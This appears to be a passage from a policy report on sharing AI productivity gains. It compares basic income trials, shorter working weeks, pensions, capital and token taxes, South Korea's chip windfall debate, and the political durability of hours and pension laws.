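The Sanders–Takano bill, by contrast, would take eight hours off the standard week of every worker it covers, whether or not they want the time. If hours kept falling in proportion to the money, a transfer of about $65,000 a year would lead the average recipient to work eight fewer hours a week. That is only a rough extrapolation, but it shows that cash is a poor tool for a government that mainly wants shorter hours. Cash is much better for finding out what people want. These recipients could have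 taken far more of the gain as time, but they took 16 cents of each dollar that way, or 29 cents counting the rest of the household. That fits the evidence from Washington State, where low-paid workers mostly wanted longer hours.

OpenResearch recipients reported better wellbeing in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second. The four-day-week trials surveyed workers after only six months, so the gains in wellbeing they found may also be temporary.

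### Why other studies find more or less

Estimates of how much people reduce their earnings for each dollar of unearned income range from nothing to about 50 cents. The highest estimate comes from Mikhail Golosov and colleagues, who used tax records to follow American lottery winners. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax and spent 60 cents more. David Cesarini and colleagues found much smaller effects among lottery winners in Sweden, who over the rest of their lives earned 17 cents less per dollar won if they won at age 20 and 4 cents less if they won at 60.

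Part of the gap comes from how researchers convert a lump sum into a yearly income. Suppose someone wins $100,000 and from then on earns $1,000 less a year. Their earnings fall by 10 cents per dollar of yearly prize income if they spend the prize over ten years, but by 40 cents if they make it last 40 years. The OpenResearch study mostly avoids this problem, because recipients spent nearly all the money as it arrived. Lottery players may also differ from people on low incomes, since they tend to be richer and more willing to take risks.

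The US government's negative income tax experiments, which it ran at four sites between 1968 and 1980, changed the reward for working as well as people's incomes. A family with no earnings got a guaranteed sum *G*, and the payment shrank by a fraction *t* of whatever it earned:

payment = *G* − *t* × earnings

With a guarantee of $10,000 and a rate of 50%, a family that earned $8,000 would receive $6,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $20,000. Below that level, the family would keep only 50 cents of each extra dollar it earned, so the substitution effect, like the income effect, pushed people to work less. In 1985 the economist Philip Robins compared the results from all four sites. Husbands worked about two full-time weeks less per year, wives and single mothers about three, and young people about four.

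Those figures probably overstate the fall. Families could get a bigger payment by hiding some of their earnings, and some did. Vivalt and colleagues list other faults, including mistakes in the random assignment and families who dropped out.

Short trials may understate the effects of a permanent income, because a payment that stops after three years is a small part of lifetime income and few people will risk a career for it. In Seattle and Denver, families promised five years of payments cut their work more than those promised three. The effects on earnings in the OpenResearch study also grew over time. However, recipients who spend each payment immediately already behave much as they might with a permanent one.

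Germany's pilot found no effect on work. From June 2021, an association called Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid €1,200 a month for three years to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on middle incomes. In results released in April 2025, researchers compared 107 recipients with 1,580 people who got nothing. Both groups worked about 40 hours a week. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small. If people's weekly hours typically differ by about ten, the margin of error is around two hours, so the pilot can't rule out a fall as large as the American one of 1.4 hours.

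Small samples are a wider problem. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted at least 122 American pilots since 2017. Thirty were randomised trials with published results on employment, and these pilots raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But in the four trials with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by 3.2 points. The larger trials deserve more weight, though one of them is presumably the OpenResearch study, so they add little independent support for its findings.

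None of these trials can show what happens when everybody gets the money. If a whole town receives a payment, shops sell more and may hire, which could offset some of the drop in employment from people who stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in Alaska by comparing the state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before Alaska's dividend began in 1982. The dividend left the share of people with jobs unchanged, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that extra local spending led to enough hiring to make up for the jobs people left.

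They may be right, but the dividend is too small to settle the matter. It was $1,606 in 2019, before some of the cuts politicians have made to it. At the OpenResearch rate, that much money would lower employment by only about half a percentage point, which would be hard to detect in one state's figures.

Iran's transfer was much larger. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel and bread, which it had kept artificially low, and began paying almost every resident a monthly sum. This came to about 29% of the median household's income, though inflation has since eroded it. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no fall in hours worked or in the share of people working, and some groups, such as self-employed men, worked more. However, Iranians were paying for the transfer through higher prices. A family that gets $100 and pays $80 more for fuel and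 bread is only $20 better off, so it has little reason to work less.

| Programme | Payment | Recipients | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax, 1968–80 | Guarantee that shrinks with earnings, mostly for 3–5 years | Low-income families | Two to four full-time weeks a year less |
| Alaska, from 1982 | $1,606 a year (2019) | All residents | No change in employment; more part-time work |
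| Iran, from 2010 | About 29% of median household income | Almost everyone | No fall |
| OpenResearch, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 1,000 people on low incomes | 1.4 hours a week less; employment down 3.9 points |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for 3 years | 107 people living alone | No detectable change |
| US lottery winners | Prizes | Households | 50 cents less earned per dollar |
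| Swedish lottery winners | Prizes | Individuals | 4–17 cents less earned per dollar |

Another limitation of the American trials is that recipients got $1,000 a month without paying higher taxes to fund it. A national basic income would raise taxes for nearly everyone, including the people it was meant to help.

### What a basic income would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year, the amount in the OpenResearch study, would cost $3.24 trillion. That is about a tenth of GDP and around three-fifths of federal tax revenue. Opponents tend to quote this gross cost.

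Most people would both receive the payment and pay tax towards it, so the net cost is the amount that moves from people who lose on balance to people who gain. That amount depends on the tax used to fund the payment.

Americans' wages, business income, rent, interest and dividends come to about $20 trillion a year, or $75,000 per adult. A flat 16% tax on all of it would raise $12,000 per adult, enough to cover the payments. Anyone with an income below $75,000 would receive more than they paid in tax. The table compares this tax with one that falls only on the richest fifth of adults. It divides adults into five equal groups, with round incomes that roughly resemble the American distribution.

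| Fifth of adults | Average income | Net gain with a 16% tax on everyone | Net gain with a 28.6% tax on the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $5,000 | +$11,200 | +$12,000 |
| Second | $25,000 | +$8,000 | +$12,000 |
| Middle | $50,000 | +$4,000 | +$12,000 |
| Fourth | $85,000 | −$1,600 | +$12,000 |
| Richest | $210,000 | −$21,600 | −$48,000 |
| Net cost | | $1.25 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

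The payment and the gross cost are the same in both cases, but the net cost more than doubles when only the richest pay. If the government instead charged every adult a $12,000 poll tax, the net cost would be zero, but no one would end up with more money. A low net cost therefore isn't good in itself, since it may just mean that people are mostly funding their own payments.

A tax on capital would work more like the last column. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* writes total disposable income as

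(1 − τ*K*) × capital income + (1 − τ*H*) × wages + (1 − τ*AI*) × AI income + *T*

where each τ is a tax rate and *T* is the transfer. If everybody gets an equal share of *T*, how much someone gains on balance depends on how much they have of whatever the government taxes. The paper cites Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and above 0.9 for ownership of public stock. Since most people own few shares, a tax on profits would take little from them directly, and nearly all of the payment would be a real gain.

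A government can also make the gross cost much smaller by phasing out the payment. If the payment starts at $12,000 and shrinks by 16 cents for each dollar of income, it reaches zero at an income of $75,000 and costs $1.25 trillion. People with higher incomes would fund it by paying a 16% tax on their income above $75,000. This changes the government's accounts but leaves everyone with the same amount of money as the universal payment and flat tax would.

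A faster taper saves a lot of money. At 50 cents per dollar, payments stop at $24,000 and the net cost in the example drops to about $500 billion. But people below $24,000 lose half of any extra earnings, on top of existing taxes. Many of the negative income tax experiments used this design.

Even the 16% tax would weaken the incentive to work. Someone who now keeps 80 cents of an extra dollar would keep 64, so an extra hour would pay 20% less. People who lose on balance would have less income, which would push them to work more and offset some of this. If total income still shrank by 5%, the tax would have to rise from 16% to 16.8%. So the trials probably understate how much less people would work with a national basic income, though they give no reason to think its finances would collapse.

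Replacing existing benefits would lower the bill. If the basic income replaced the first $12,000 of every retired worker's Social Security pension, the government would save about $650 billion and could cut the tax to about 13%. But some 54 million pensioners would get nothing new and would still pay the tax on their other income.

### When cash raises prices

A transfer gives people more money to spend but doesn't put more goods in the shops. Whether prices rise depends on where the money comes from and how easily sellers can supply more.

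If the government taxes one family $1,000 and gives it to another that buys much the same things, total spending barely changes. If it taxes people who would have saved the money, spending rises. Spending rises most when the government borrows or creates the money, because nobody has to cut back.

Extra spending needn't raise prices if workers are idle and shops could serve more customers. In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households, which in total equalled over 15% of local GDP. Dennis Egger and colleagues found that prices rose by only about 0.1%, as local businesses sold more without needing much more labour or equipment.

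The United States sent most adults $1,400 in March 2021, when factories and ports were struggling to keep up with demand and the government was borrowing heavily. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that all pandemic support, including these cheques, may have added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of that year. In Iran the higher fuel prices brought in less than the transfers cost, and the government covered part of the gap by borrowing, including from the central bank. Prices roughly doubled in three years, although sanctions also contributed.

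In theory, a transfer that passes on an AI productivity gain is less likely to raise prices. In the example economy, output grows by 25% before the government pays anything out, and the tax and transfer only move spending power from some people to others. But the extra output may not be what people want. If AI makes software and legal advice cheap while recipients want bigger flats, rents will rise until builders meet the demand, and landlords will collect part of the transfer.

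### South Korea's chip windfall

South Korea now has money from AI to share because Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make most of the advanced memory chips that data centres need. Jung (2026), in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*, reports that the government expected the two firms to pay about 125 trillion won ($82 billion at the time) in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than they paid in 2025. Samsung's memory-chip staff could each get a bonus of up to 600 million won (around $400,000).

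Other households have seen little of the boom. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that household income fell by 2.1% after inflation in the year to the third quarter. Retail sales dropped by 4.2% in October alone, the steepest fall since July 2020. *Drunk on chip boom, policies pull apart in South Korea* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the central bank expects the economy to grow by 3.9% this year but private consumption by only 1.8%.

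In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, then the president's chief of staff for policy, proposed a "national dividend" that would pay surplus tax revenue from the AI boom to all citizens. He argued that the gains were "not the achievement of any single company". President Lee Jae Myung told *The Economist* that using part of the excess profits for a form of basic income could be "one of the very useful policy options". Business groups objected to any outside say in how firms share their profits. Others pointed out that nobody had called oil refiners' windfalls in earlier booms public property. Jung found the government divided, with the finance and budget ministries both wanting to save the money.

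The government initially sided with those who wanted to save the windfall. On August 21 the budget ministry announced a Future Fund (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). The ministry calculates what tax revenue would be if it kept growing at its average rate of the past decade, and any forecast revenue above that trend goes into the fund. If the trend pointed to 400 trillion won and the forecast was 500 trillion, the fund would get 100 trillion. The government can withdraw money in years when revenue falls below the trend.

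The Future Fund will pay for AI and biotech projects, regional development, education, and help for young people with jobs and housing. Prokerala's *Chip boom* (2026) reports that Budget Minister Park Hong-geun opposed spending the windfall on "one-off expenditures". The plan also ends a 1972 rule that automatically gave schools 20.79% of domestic tax revenue. Regional education chiefs are fighting this change because the old rule would have given them a fifth of the windfall.

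Then, on November 30, Kim Min-seok, leader of the ruling Democratic Party, revived the cash idea by suggesting on social media that it was time to consider paying out excess tax revenue as a national dividend or "K-Bonus". Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the opposition People Power Party, replied that people needed jobs, not dividends. Within a day Kim Min-seok called the K-Bonus just an idea, according to 이데일리's *김민석 "K보너스, 아이디어 차원"…野 "국민경제 망치는 길"* (2026), but he still defended the principle that the state and the public had helped to create the windfall and so had some claim to it. *김민석, 반도체 초과세수 국민배당 제안에 비판 쏟아지자 재반박 “국민 기여 있다”* (이, 2026) covers the exchange.

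Parliament passed the 2027 budget on December 2 without a K-Bonus. The Future Fund is now expected to start with 201.5 trillion won, or about $150 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). It plans to spend 39 trillion won in 2027 and has about 129 trillion won in reserves.

The government can adjust a fund's planned spending by up to 20%, and this rule determines the size of the possible bonus. The Democratic Party's policy chief, Kwon Chil-seung, suggested that the rule left room for discretion. Twenty per cent of 39 trillion won is 7.8 trillion, which would give each of South Korea's nearly 52 million people about 150,000 won, or $113.

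Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute says the government can't legally do this. The 20% rule covers programmes already in the spending plan, and a national dividend isn't one of them. The government could move the 129 trillion won of reserves into its general budget, but parliament would still have to approve a supplementary budget before anyone received a bonus.

The opposition also says a bonus would push up prices. The central bank raised its interest rate to 3.25% in late November, the third rise since the summer, and a People Power Party spokesman complained that the ruling party wanted to add money to the economy while the bank was withdrawing it. The tax comes largely from export profits, so it does little to reduce spending in Korean shops, and almost all of the bonus would add to demand. But 7.8 trillion won is only about 0.3% of GDP, and shops are short of customers. Yoo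 attributes the above-target inflation mainly to wars and expensive oil, which a $113 payment would barely affect.

A better objection is that the money may not last. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) warns that the tax windfalls could disappear from 2029. A single payment of $113 does no harm if that happens, but voters may come to expect it every year.

South Korea could afford something close to that if it invested the Future Fund and spent only the returns, as Norway does with its oil fund. A return of 3% after inflation on 201.5 trillion won would pay every resident about 117,000 won a year indefinitely. But the government plans to spend nearly a fifth of the money in the first year.

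## What each channel delivers as wages shrink

A shorter week and a pay-as-you-go pension both pass on part of what workers earn, so both deliver less when wages become a smaller share of income. That share is already falling in the United States. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, and the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series shows that it was 1.6% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier. The International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure and reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter, while profits took a record share. The decline began long before generative AI, so it is weak evidence of how AI will affect wages,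 and economists have to rely on models to estimate that.

### Three scenarios for wages

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka, compares three scenarios. AI could remain a tool that people use, it could take over some essential tasks completely, or it could take over all of them. In the model, output *Y* depends on physical capital *K*, which includes computers and robots, and on the cognitive work *S* that directs it:

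*Y* = *F*(*K*, *S*), where *S* = *G*(*H*, *A*)

*H* is human cognitive work and *A* is the work AI does. Capital and cognitive work need each other, since a factory is useless without instructions and instructions are useless without a factory. Wages depend on whether *H* and *A* need each other too. A number ω describes this. If ω is below zero, AI is useful only together with people. If it is between zero and one, AI can do the work alone. When *H* and *A* carry equal weight, people's share of all the pay for cognitive work is

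1 / (1 + (*A*/*H*)^ω)

The table shows how this share changes as AI becomes more plentiful, using two illustrative values of ω.

| Units of AI per unit of human work | People's share if AI is a tool (ω = −1) | People's share if AI can replace them (ω = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1% |

When AI is a tool, human work becomes the scarce input, and firms pay most for whatever is scarce. Growiec and colleagues expect AI's share of income to rise at first and then shrink towards zero, so the labour share recovers.

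With partial automation, the labour share reaches the same level, but more slowly. Suppose AI can read scans and write up notes, but a nurse still has to move the patient. Once scans take no time to read, the hospital can treat more patients only by finding more nurses, so it bids up their pay. Whatever is hard to automate therefore takes up a growing share of spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

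With full automation, no task needs a person. Korinek and Juelfs point out that nobody can earn more for a job than it costs to have a machine do it, and that cost keeps falling. Labour's share of income tends to zero. Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go to the owners of computers and robots, because software is easy to copy but somebody has to build the hardware it runs on. Their prediction that hardware owners will receive this income depends on competition. A company with a much better model than its rivals could keep charging for it, and their paper deliberately leaves market power unspecified.

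The paper also gives no dates. If the labour share took 40 years to recover, that would be little help to someone who lost their job in the first five.

Some workers could lose income even if the labour share did not fall. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, sort workers by how AI affects them. Pay for engineers who build AI grows faster than the economy. Pay for doctors and teachers, whom AI helps but can't replace, grows in line with the economy. Translators, routine coders and customer-service staff compete with AI directly, so their pay falls even as output rises.

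Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI can raise wages while raising output more, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between labour and AI when their relative cost changes. If ordinary physical capital receives a third of income, this happens when the elasticity is between one and three, while above three wages fall.

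### What a fifth off the working year is worth

Growiec and colleagues don't discuss working hours, but we can use the labour share to value them. At the going wage, a fifth of all working hours is worth 12% of output when the labour share is 60%, 6% when it is 30% and 1% when it is 5%.

The table applies this to the example economy of 75 workers and 25 pensioners after the 25% productivity gain, with output fixed at $8.44 million. A 15% contribution on wages funds pensions, and a 20% tax on profits funds the direct transfer, which is shared among all 100 adults.

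| Labour share | Annual pay | Value of a fifth off the year | Pension | Direct transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $67,500 | $13,500 | $30,375 | $6,750 |
| 30% | $33,750 | $6,750 | $15,200 | $11,800 |
| 5% | $5,625 | $1,125 | $2,530 | $16,000 |

At a 5% labour share, an employer who gives someone a fifth of the year off at full pay transfers only $1,125. The earlier calculations assumed that machines stop when people go home, so output falls in proportion to hours. If the machines run themselves and an hour of work adds only its wage to output, giving everyone a fifth of the year off would reduce national output by only about 1%. A government could then introduce a three-day week without much resistance from employers, but workers couldn't live on their pay.

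The table is pessimistic because it holds output fixed. If output doubled while the labour share halved to 30%, total wages would stay the same. At a 5% labour share, output would have to grow twelvefold to keep them the same.

Wage-funded pensions shrink in the same proportion as wages, and raising the contribution rate works only up to a point. To keep pensions at 9% of output, the rate would have to go from 15% to 30% at a 30% labour share, and to an impossible 180% at a 5% share. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that any tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

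*s* / (1 + ε*s*)

Here *s* is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue is 46% of output at a 60% labour share, 26% at 30% and 5% at 5%. Collecting that 26% would take a tax rate of 87%, and it would be barely more than the total from all American taxes today, about 25% of GDP.

Earlier retirement has the same limit, because somebody has to pay for the extra pensions. A government could fund them from profits instead of wages and keep lowering the pension age as the economy needed fewer workers, from 57 to 45 and then to 30. By then, the pension would effectively be a basic income for most adults.

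### Whom each channel reaches

| Channel | People in work | Displaced workers | Unpaid carers | Young people without a job | Pensioners | People in countries with no AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours | Yes | Only if firms share out the work | No | Only if firms share out the work | No | Only those in work |
| Earlier retirement | Near pension age | If old enough | If the state credits care | No | No | If local wages can pay for it |
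| Larger wage-funded pensions | Later | Later, and less | If the state credits care | Decades later | Yes | If local wages rise |
| Larger funded pensions | Later | Later, and less | Rarely | Decades later | If they saved | If the fund owns foreign shares |
| UBI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If their government can tax AI income |
| Public-fund dividend or universal basic capital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it includes foreign shares |

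A daughter who looks after a parent full time has no employer who could shorten her week, and a 20-year-old who never finds a first job builds up no pension. Many other proposals for helping workers wouldn't help them either. Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that Amodei also wants tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. Both would help an office worker whose job is at risk, but not the carer or the 20-year-old.

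Even a UBI cannot distribute income that leaves the country. Suppose AI and its hardware earn $100 million in a country and foreigners own 80% of them. Residents receive $20 million before tax. Growiec and colleagues remark that it makes no difference to residents whether the other $80 million goes to foreigners or to an AI acting on its own account.

A government can still collect some of that money by taxing what AI firms sell to local customers, although the firms may raise their prices in response. It can also own foreign shares, as Norway's oil fund does, if it can afford to buy them. Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that full automation would require a global basic income, but no existing institution could collect the taxes to fund one.

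### Taxing capital, tokens and spending

Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so AI can worsen their budgets even as the economy grows. For the EU, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in its main scenario automation makes the economy 12% larger, but deficits rise by nearly 1% of output if public services keep up with demand. The effect on budgets is worse when foreigners own the new capital, because profits that leave the country escape its consumption taxes and, depending on the tax rules, its capital taxes.

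Bastani and colleagues also find that if pensions and other benefits rose only with prices or wages, the saving would more than offset that rise of nearly 1% of output. People who live on those benefits would bear the cost, because their incomes would grow more slowly than the economy.

Growiec and colleagues would rather tax capital and pay out the money as a UBI. Under full automation, income goes to capital, and few people own much of it. The UBI would have to rise with capital income, or it would soon be small relative to an economy that doubled every few years.

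Taxing capital is difficult because its owners can move. An existing data centre is hard to relocate, but its owner can build the next one abroad or book profits in a tax haven. Growiec and colleagues therefore think that heavy capital taxes would often need international agreement. Land can't move, which makes it attractive to tax, but they cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of all income.

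They also consider a plan by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The state would auction permits to build robots or computing capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens. In the model, this works like a capital tax combined with a UBI. It is harder to avoid than a capital tax because companies pay before they build.

A token tax is a charge on AI output, counted in tokens, the short pieces of text a language model produces. Growiec and colleagues think it could reduce inequality at first, because so few people own AI firms. They expect it to raise almost nothing in the long run, because competition and copying would leave little income in software. This again assumes that no company keeps a lasting lead. A token tax may still be worth having in a country with no AI firms, because the government could tax local customers' use of AI even when the profits go abroad.

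Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on the tokens consumers use but not on those businesses use, because taxing a firm's tools discourages it from adopting them. They object to taxes on computing hardware and robots for the same reason, at least while people still consume most of what the economy produces.

They would rely mainly on a general consumption tax. It taxes spending from every source, including wages, profits and existing wealth. It also doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction whether people spend their money now or later. On their figures, a consumption tax that replaced all existing American taxes would need a rate of about 37.5%. A basic income costing a tenth of GDP would add another 15 percentage points.

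Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a capital tax does. If an owner makes $100 million in profit, spends $10 million and reinvests the rest, a 25% tax on profit collects $25 million this year, while a 25% tax on spending collects $2.5 million. The government collects more from the spending tax only when the owner or the owner's heirs spend the reinvested money.

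Korinek and Lockwood can accept the delay because the reinvested money makes the economy larger. They would switch to taxing capital if AI systems, or owners who already had everything they wanted, reinvested nearly all their income and people never got to consume it. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax in that case takes about 4% of AI capital a year. Their argument for delay is sound if the aim is to maximise what people can consume over the long run. It is less persuasive for people who lose their wages next year, and their loss is a good reason to tax profits somewhat from the start.

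But profits may be too small at first. Jackson and Kanik find that when AI begins to spread, even a monopoly's profits can't compensate all the workers AI replaces, so the government would also have to tax people whose wages AI raises, such as machine-learning engineers. Later, profits grow enough to cover the full cost.

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation before its profits could fund a UBI worth 11% of GDP, if the public received 15% of those profits. If the public received a third, the required productivity would be about half as high. Both figures are for an economy in which no new jobs appear.

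### Sharing ownership before the profits arrive

Growiec and colleagues find universal basic capital the most promising policy. It gives everyone a stake in firms or a fund. In the model, a UBI paid from capital taxes can produce the same incomes. But owners who are taxed every year have a reason to hide profits, move them abroad and lobby for the UBI to grow more slowly. People who own shares receive more when profits rise, without anyone having to vote for an increase.

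People must not be able to sell their stakes. Otherwise those short of cash would sell to those with money to spare, and ownership would soon become concentrated again.

Shares also help with capital flight. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that a shareholder keeps receiving dividends wherever the company moves, while a government can tax only firms that do business within its reach. This protects a stake the public already has, but a founder who expects to give up shares can still set up the company in another country. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each firm's contribution on its sales in the country, so that a firm couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

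Trammell and Ho also ask why the government should give people shares rather than cash they could use to buy their own. One answer is that many people would save too little, perhaps because they are used to living on wages. Another is that small investors often can't buy into private companies, while a large public fund can. They add that wide ownership may protect everyone from a few very powerful owners.

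Korinek and Lockwood argue for acquiring these stakes early, as insurance. If AI takes over most work, the stakes become valuable just as wages and wage taxes collapse. The same reasoning supports having both wage-funded and funded pensions.

How much a stake in firms insures against lost wages depends on its size. In the example economy, a 10% stake in all firms pays $3,375 per adult at a 60% labour share and about $8,000 at a 5% share. But average wage income falls from about $50,600 per adult to $4,200, so the increase in the payout makes up only a tenth of the loss. A 5% stake, the size Altman was floating in July, would make up a twentieth, even if it covered every firm in the country and not just the AI companies. If output doubled while the labour share fell to 5%, a 10% stake would make up 30% of the lost wages.

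Sanders's bill goes much further, with a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The tax would create a fund that Sanders values at nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). The returns would pay for health care, education, housing and cash payments. In one survey, more than two-thirds of Americans supported a transfer of this size (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). If the government spent 3% of the fund a year, as Norway does with its own fund, it would have $210 billion, or about $780 for each of 270 million adults. A basic income of $12,000 a year would cost 15 times as much.

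In theory, a one-time tax on existing wealth is very efficient because owners have already invested and can't avoid it by investing less. But Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical. Owners would call it expropriation, and investors who had seen a government take half of a company would expect it to happen again. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes related proposals for taxes that companies pay in shares. A small annual payment in shares would build public ownership more slowly than Sanders's bill but might frighten investors less.

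The government can also buy shares at the market price, which avoids any charge of expropriation. But this insurance is cheapest when investors doubt AI will succeed, which is also when voters are least likely to see the need for it.

### If human work stays scarce

The strongest argument for relying on capital ownership assumes full automation, which may never happen. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out the objection formally. Moravec's paradox is the observation that engineers can automate calculation more easily than everyday physical skills such as folding laundry. Suppose that output combines cognitive work *C* and physical work *P*:

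*Y* = *Z* × *C*^(1 − β) × *P*^β

*Z* is the general level of technology and β lies between zero and one. If AI does all the cognitive work but people must still do one essential physical task, the labour share settles at β, however much AI there is. If β is 0.3, cutting the working year by a fifth is still worth 6% of output, and wages keep growing as the economy grows.

The formula assumes that spending on physical work stays a fixed share of the total. Wages could be higher than the formula implies if people wanted much more care and building work as they got richer, and lower if they found substitutes for it. People may also keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic" jobs, and performing live music might be an example.

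This objection is consistent with Growiec and colleagues' model, since it describes their partial-automation scenario. The disagreement is about whether some essential task will always need a person, which nobody can settle in advance. The labour share would lose its protection once robots could do the last such task cheaply. But as long as one remains, shorter hours are still a strong channel, and it would be a mistake to give up on them because of what full automation might do.

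They would also reduce output. If nursing time limits how many patients a hospital can treat, a four-day week for nurses means fewer patients treated, and better software won't make up for it. The nurses could afford the time off because their pay would be rising. But a translator replaced by AI might have to retrain as a nurse to benefit, and would need some other income in the meantime.

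## How hours laws, pensions and dividends have survived political attack

Passing on a productivity gain takes decades, and few governments last that long, so an hours law, pension or dividend has to survive politicians who dislike it. Parliaments seldom repeal an established programme. More often they change an overtime rule, an indexation formula or a pension age, and people end up with less than the law seems to promise.

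### A 35-hour law and a 39-hour week

France's main right-wing parties opposed the 35-hour week but didn't repeal it while they governed from 2002 to 2012. The law allows longer weeks but requires overtime pay after 35 hours, so raising that threshold back to 39 would have taken the overtime premium from people who still worked 39. Many others worked 39 hours and took the difference as extra days off, which they would have lost. Employers also had less reason to demand repeal after 2003, when the government stopped making the payroll tax cuts conditional on a 35-hour week.

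Instead, the government made long hours easier and cheaper. Between 2002 and 2004 it raised the normal annual limit on overtime from 130 hours per worker to 220. Returning to the 39-hour week required 180 hours of overtime a year (four hours in each of 45 working weeks), which the new limit allowed. In 2007 Nicolas Sarkozy exempted overtime pay from income tax. The Socialist François Hollande ended the exemption in 2012, and Emmanuel Macron restored it in 2019, up to a limit.

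Hollande's government also weakened the 35-hour week. Its 2016 labour law let firms negotiate the overtime premium down from 25% to 10%, even if their industry's agreement set a higher rate. That reduction lowers the cost of a 39-hour week from the equivalent of 40 hours at the normal rate to 39.4. The legal week is still 35 hours, but full-time employees in France usually work about 39.

Spain's legal limit has been 40 hours a week since 1983. In December 2024 the left-wing coalition government agreed with the unions to lower it to 37.5 at the same pay, but Congress rejected the bill in September 2025 by 178 votes to 170. The conservative People's Party (PP), the far-right Vox and the Catalan party Junts voted against it, and Junts said small firms couldn't afford it.

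The 37.5-hour week was among about ten labour measures that lapsed when parliament dissolved before the election of November 29, 2026 (Qué!, *El 29-N deja en el aire la jornada de 37,5 horas*, 2026). El Plural's *El Gobierno se deja una larga lista de medidas laborales pendientes* (2026) attributes the unfinished measures to disagreements between the coalition partners as well as to the blocked Congress. The Socialists campaigned on completing the cut to 37.5 hours and then negotiating a 35-hour week (Qué!, *La jornada laboral de 37,5 horas llega al programa del PSOE*, 2026). On December 2 the labour ministry accepted that the cut was still pending, while the PP preferred flexible schedules and "hour banks", which let people save up extra hours and take them off later (Qué!, *Trabajo admite que la reducción de la jornada laboral queda pendiente*, 2026).

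Opponents of shorter hours had a much easier task in Spain than in France, because they only had to stop workers from getting something new, while French opponents would have had to take away days off that workers already had.

American overtime law came to cover a smaller share of salaried workers without anyone voting to narrow it. Salaried managers and professionals have an automatic right to overtime pay only if they earn less than a threshold, which the government sets in dollars and rarely updates. More than 60% of full-time salaried workers earned less than the threshold in 1975, but fewer than 10% did in 2016. The Biden administration raised the threshold in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck down the increase. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this kind of change "drift". Opponents who lack the majority to repeal a programme can still weaken it by blocking updates.

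### Why Thatcher and Reagan cut pensions less than they planned

Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan both wanted a smaller welfare state and won large election victories. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson argues that they achieved less than they had planned because the politics of cutting a programme differ from those of creating one. Pensioners know what a cut costs them, while each taxpayer saves too little to notice. Politicians who want to cut therefore try to avoid blame by making the cut hard to see, delaying it, or sparing the people most likely to protest.

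Reagan first tried to cut pensions openly and immediately. In May 1981 his administration proposed that people who retired at 62 get 55% of a full pension instead of 80%, starting the following January. Within days the Senate voted 96–0 for a resolution against the proposal. Two years later, with the pension fund about to run out of money, Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. This was a large cut, but it didn't begin until 2000, and it applies in full only to people born in 1960 or later, who were 23 or younger when Congress passed the law.

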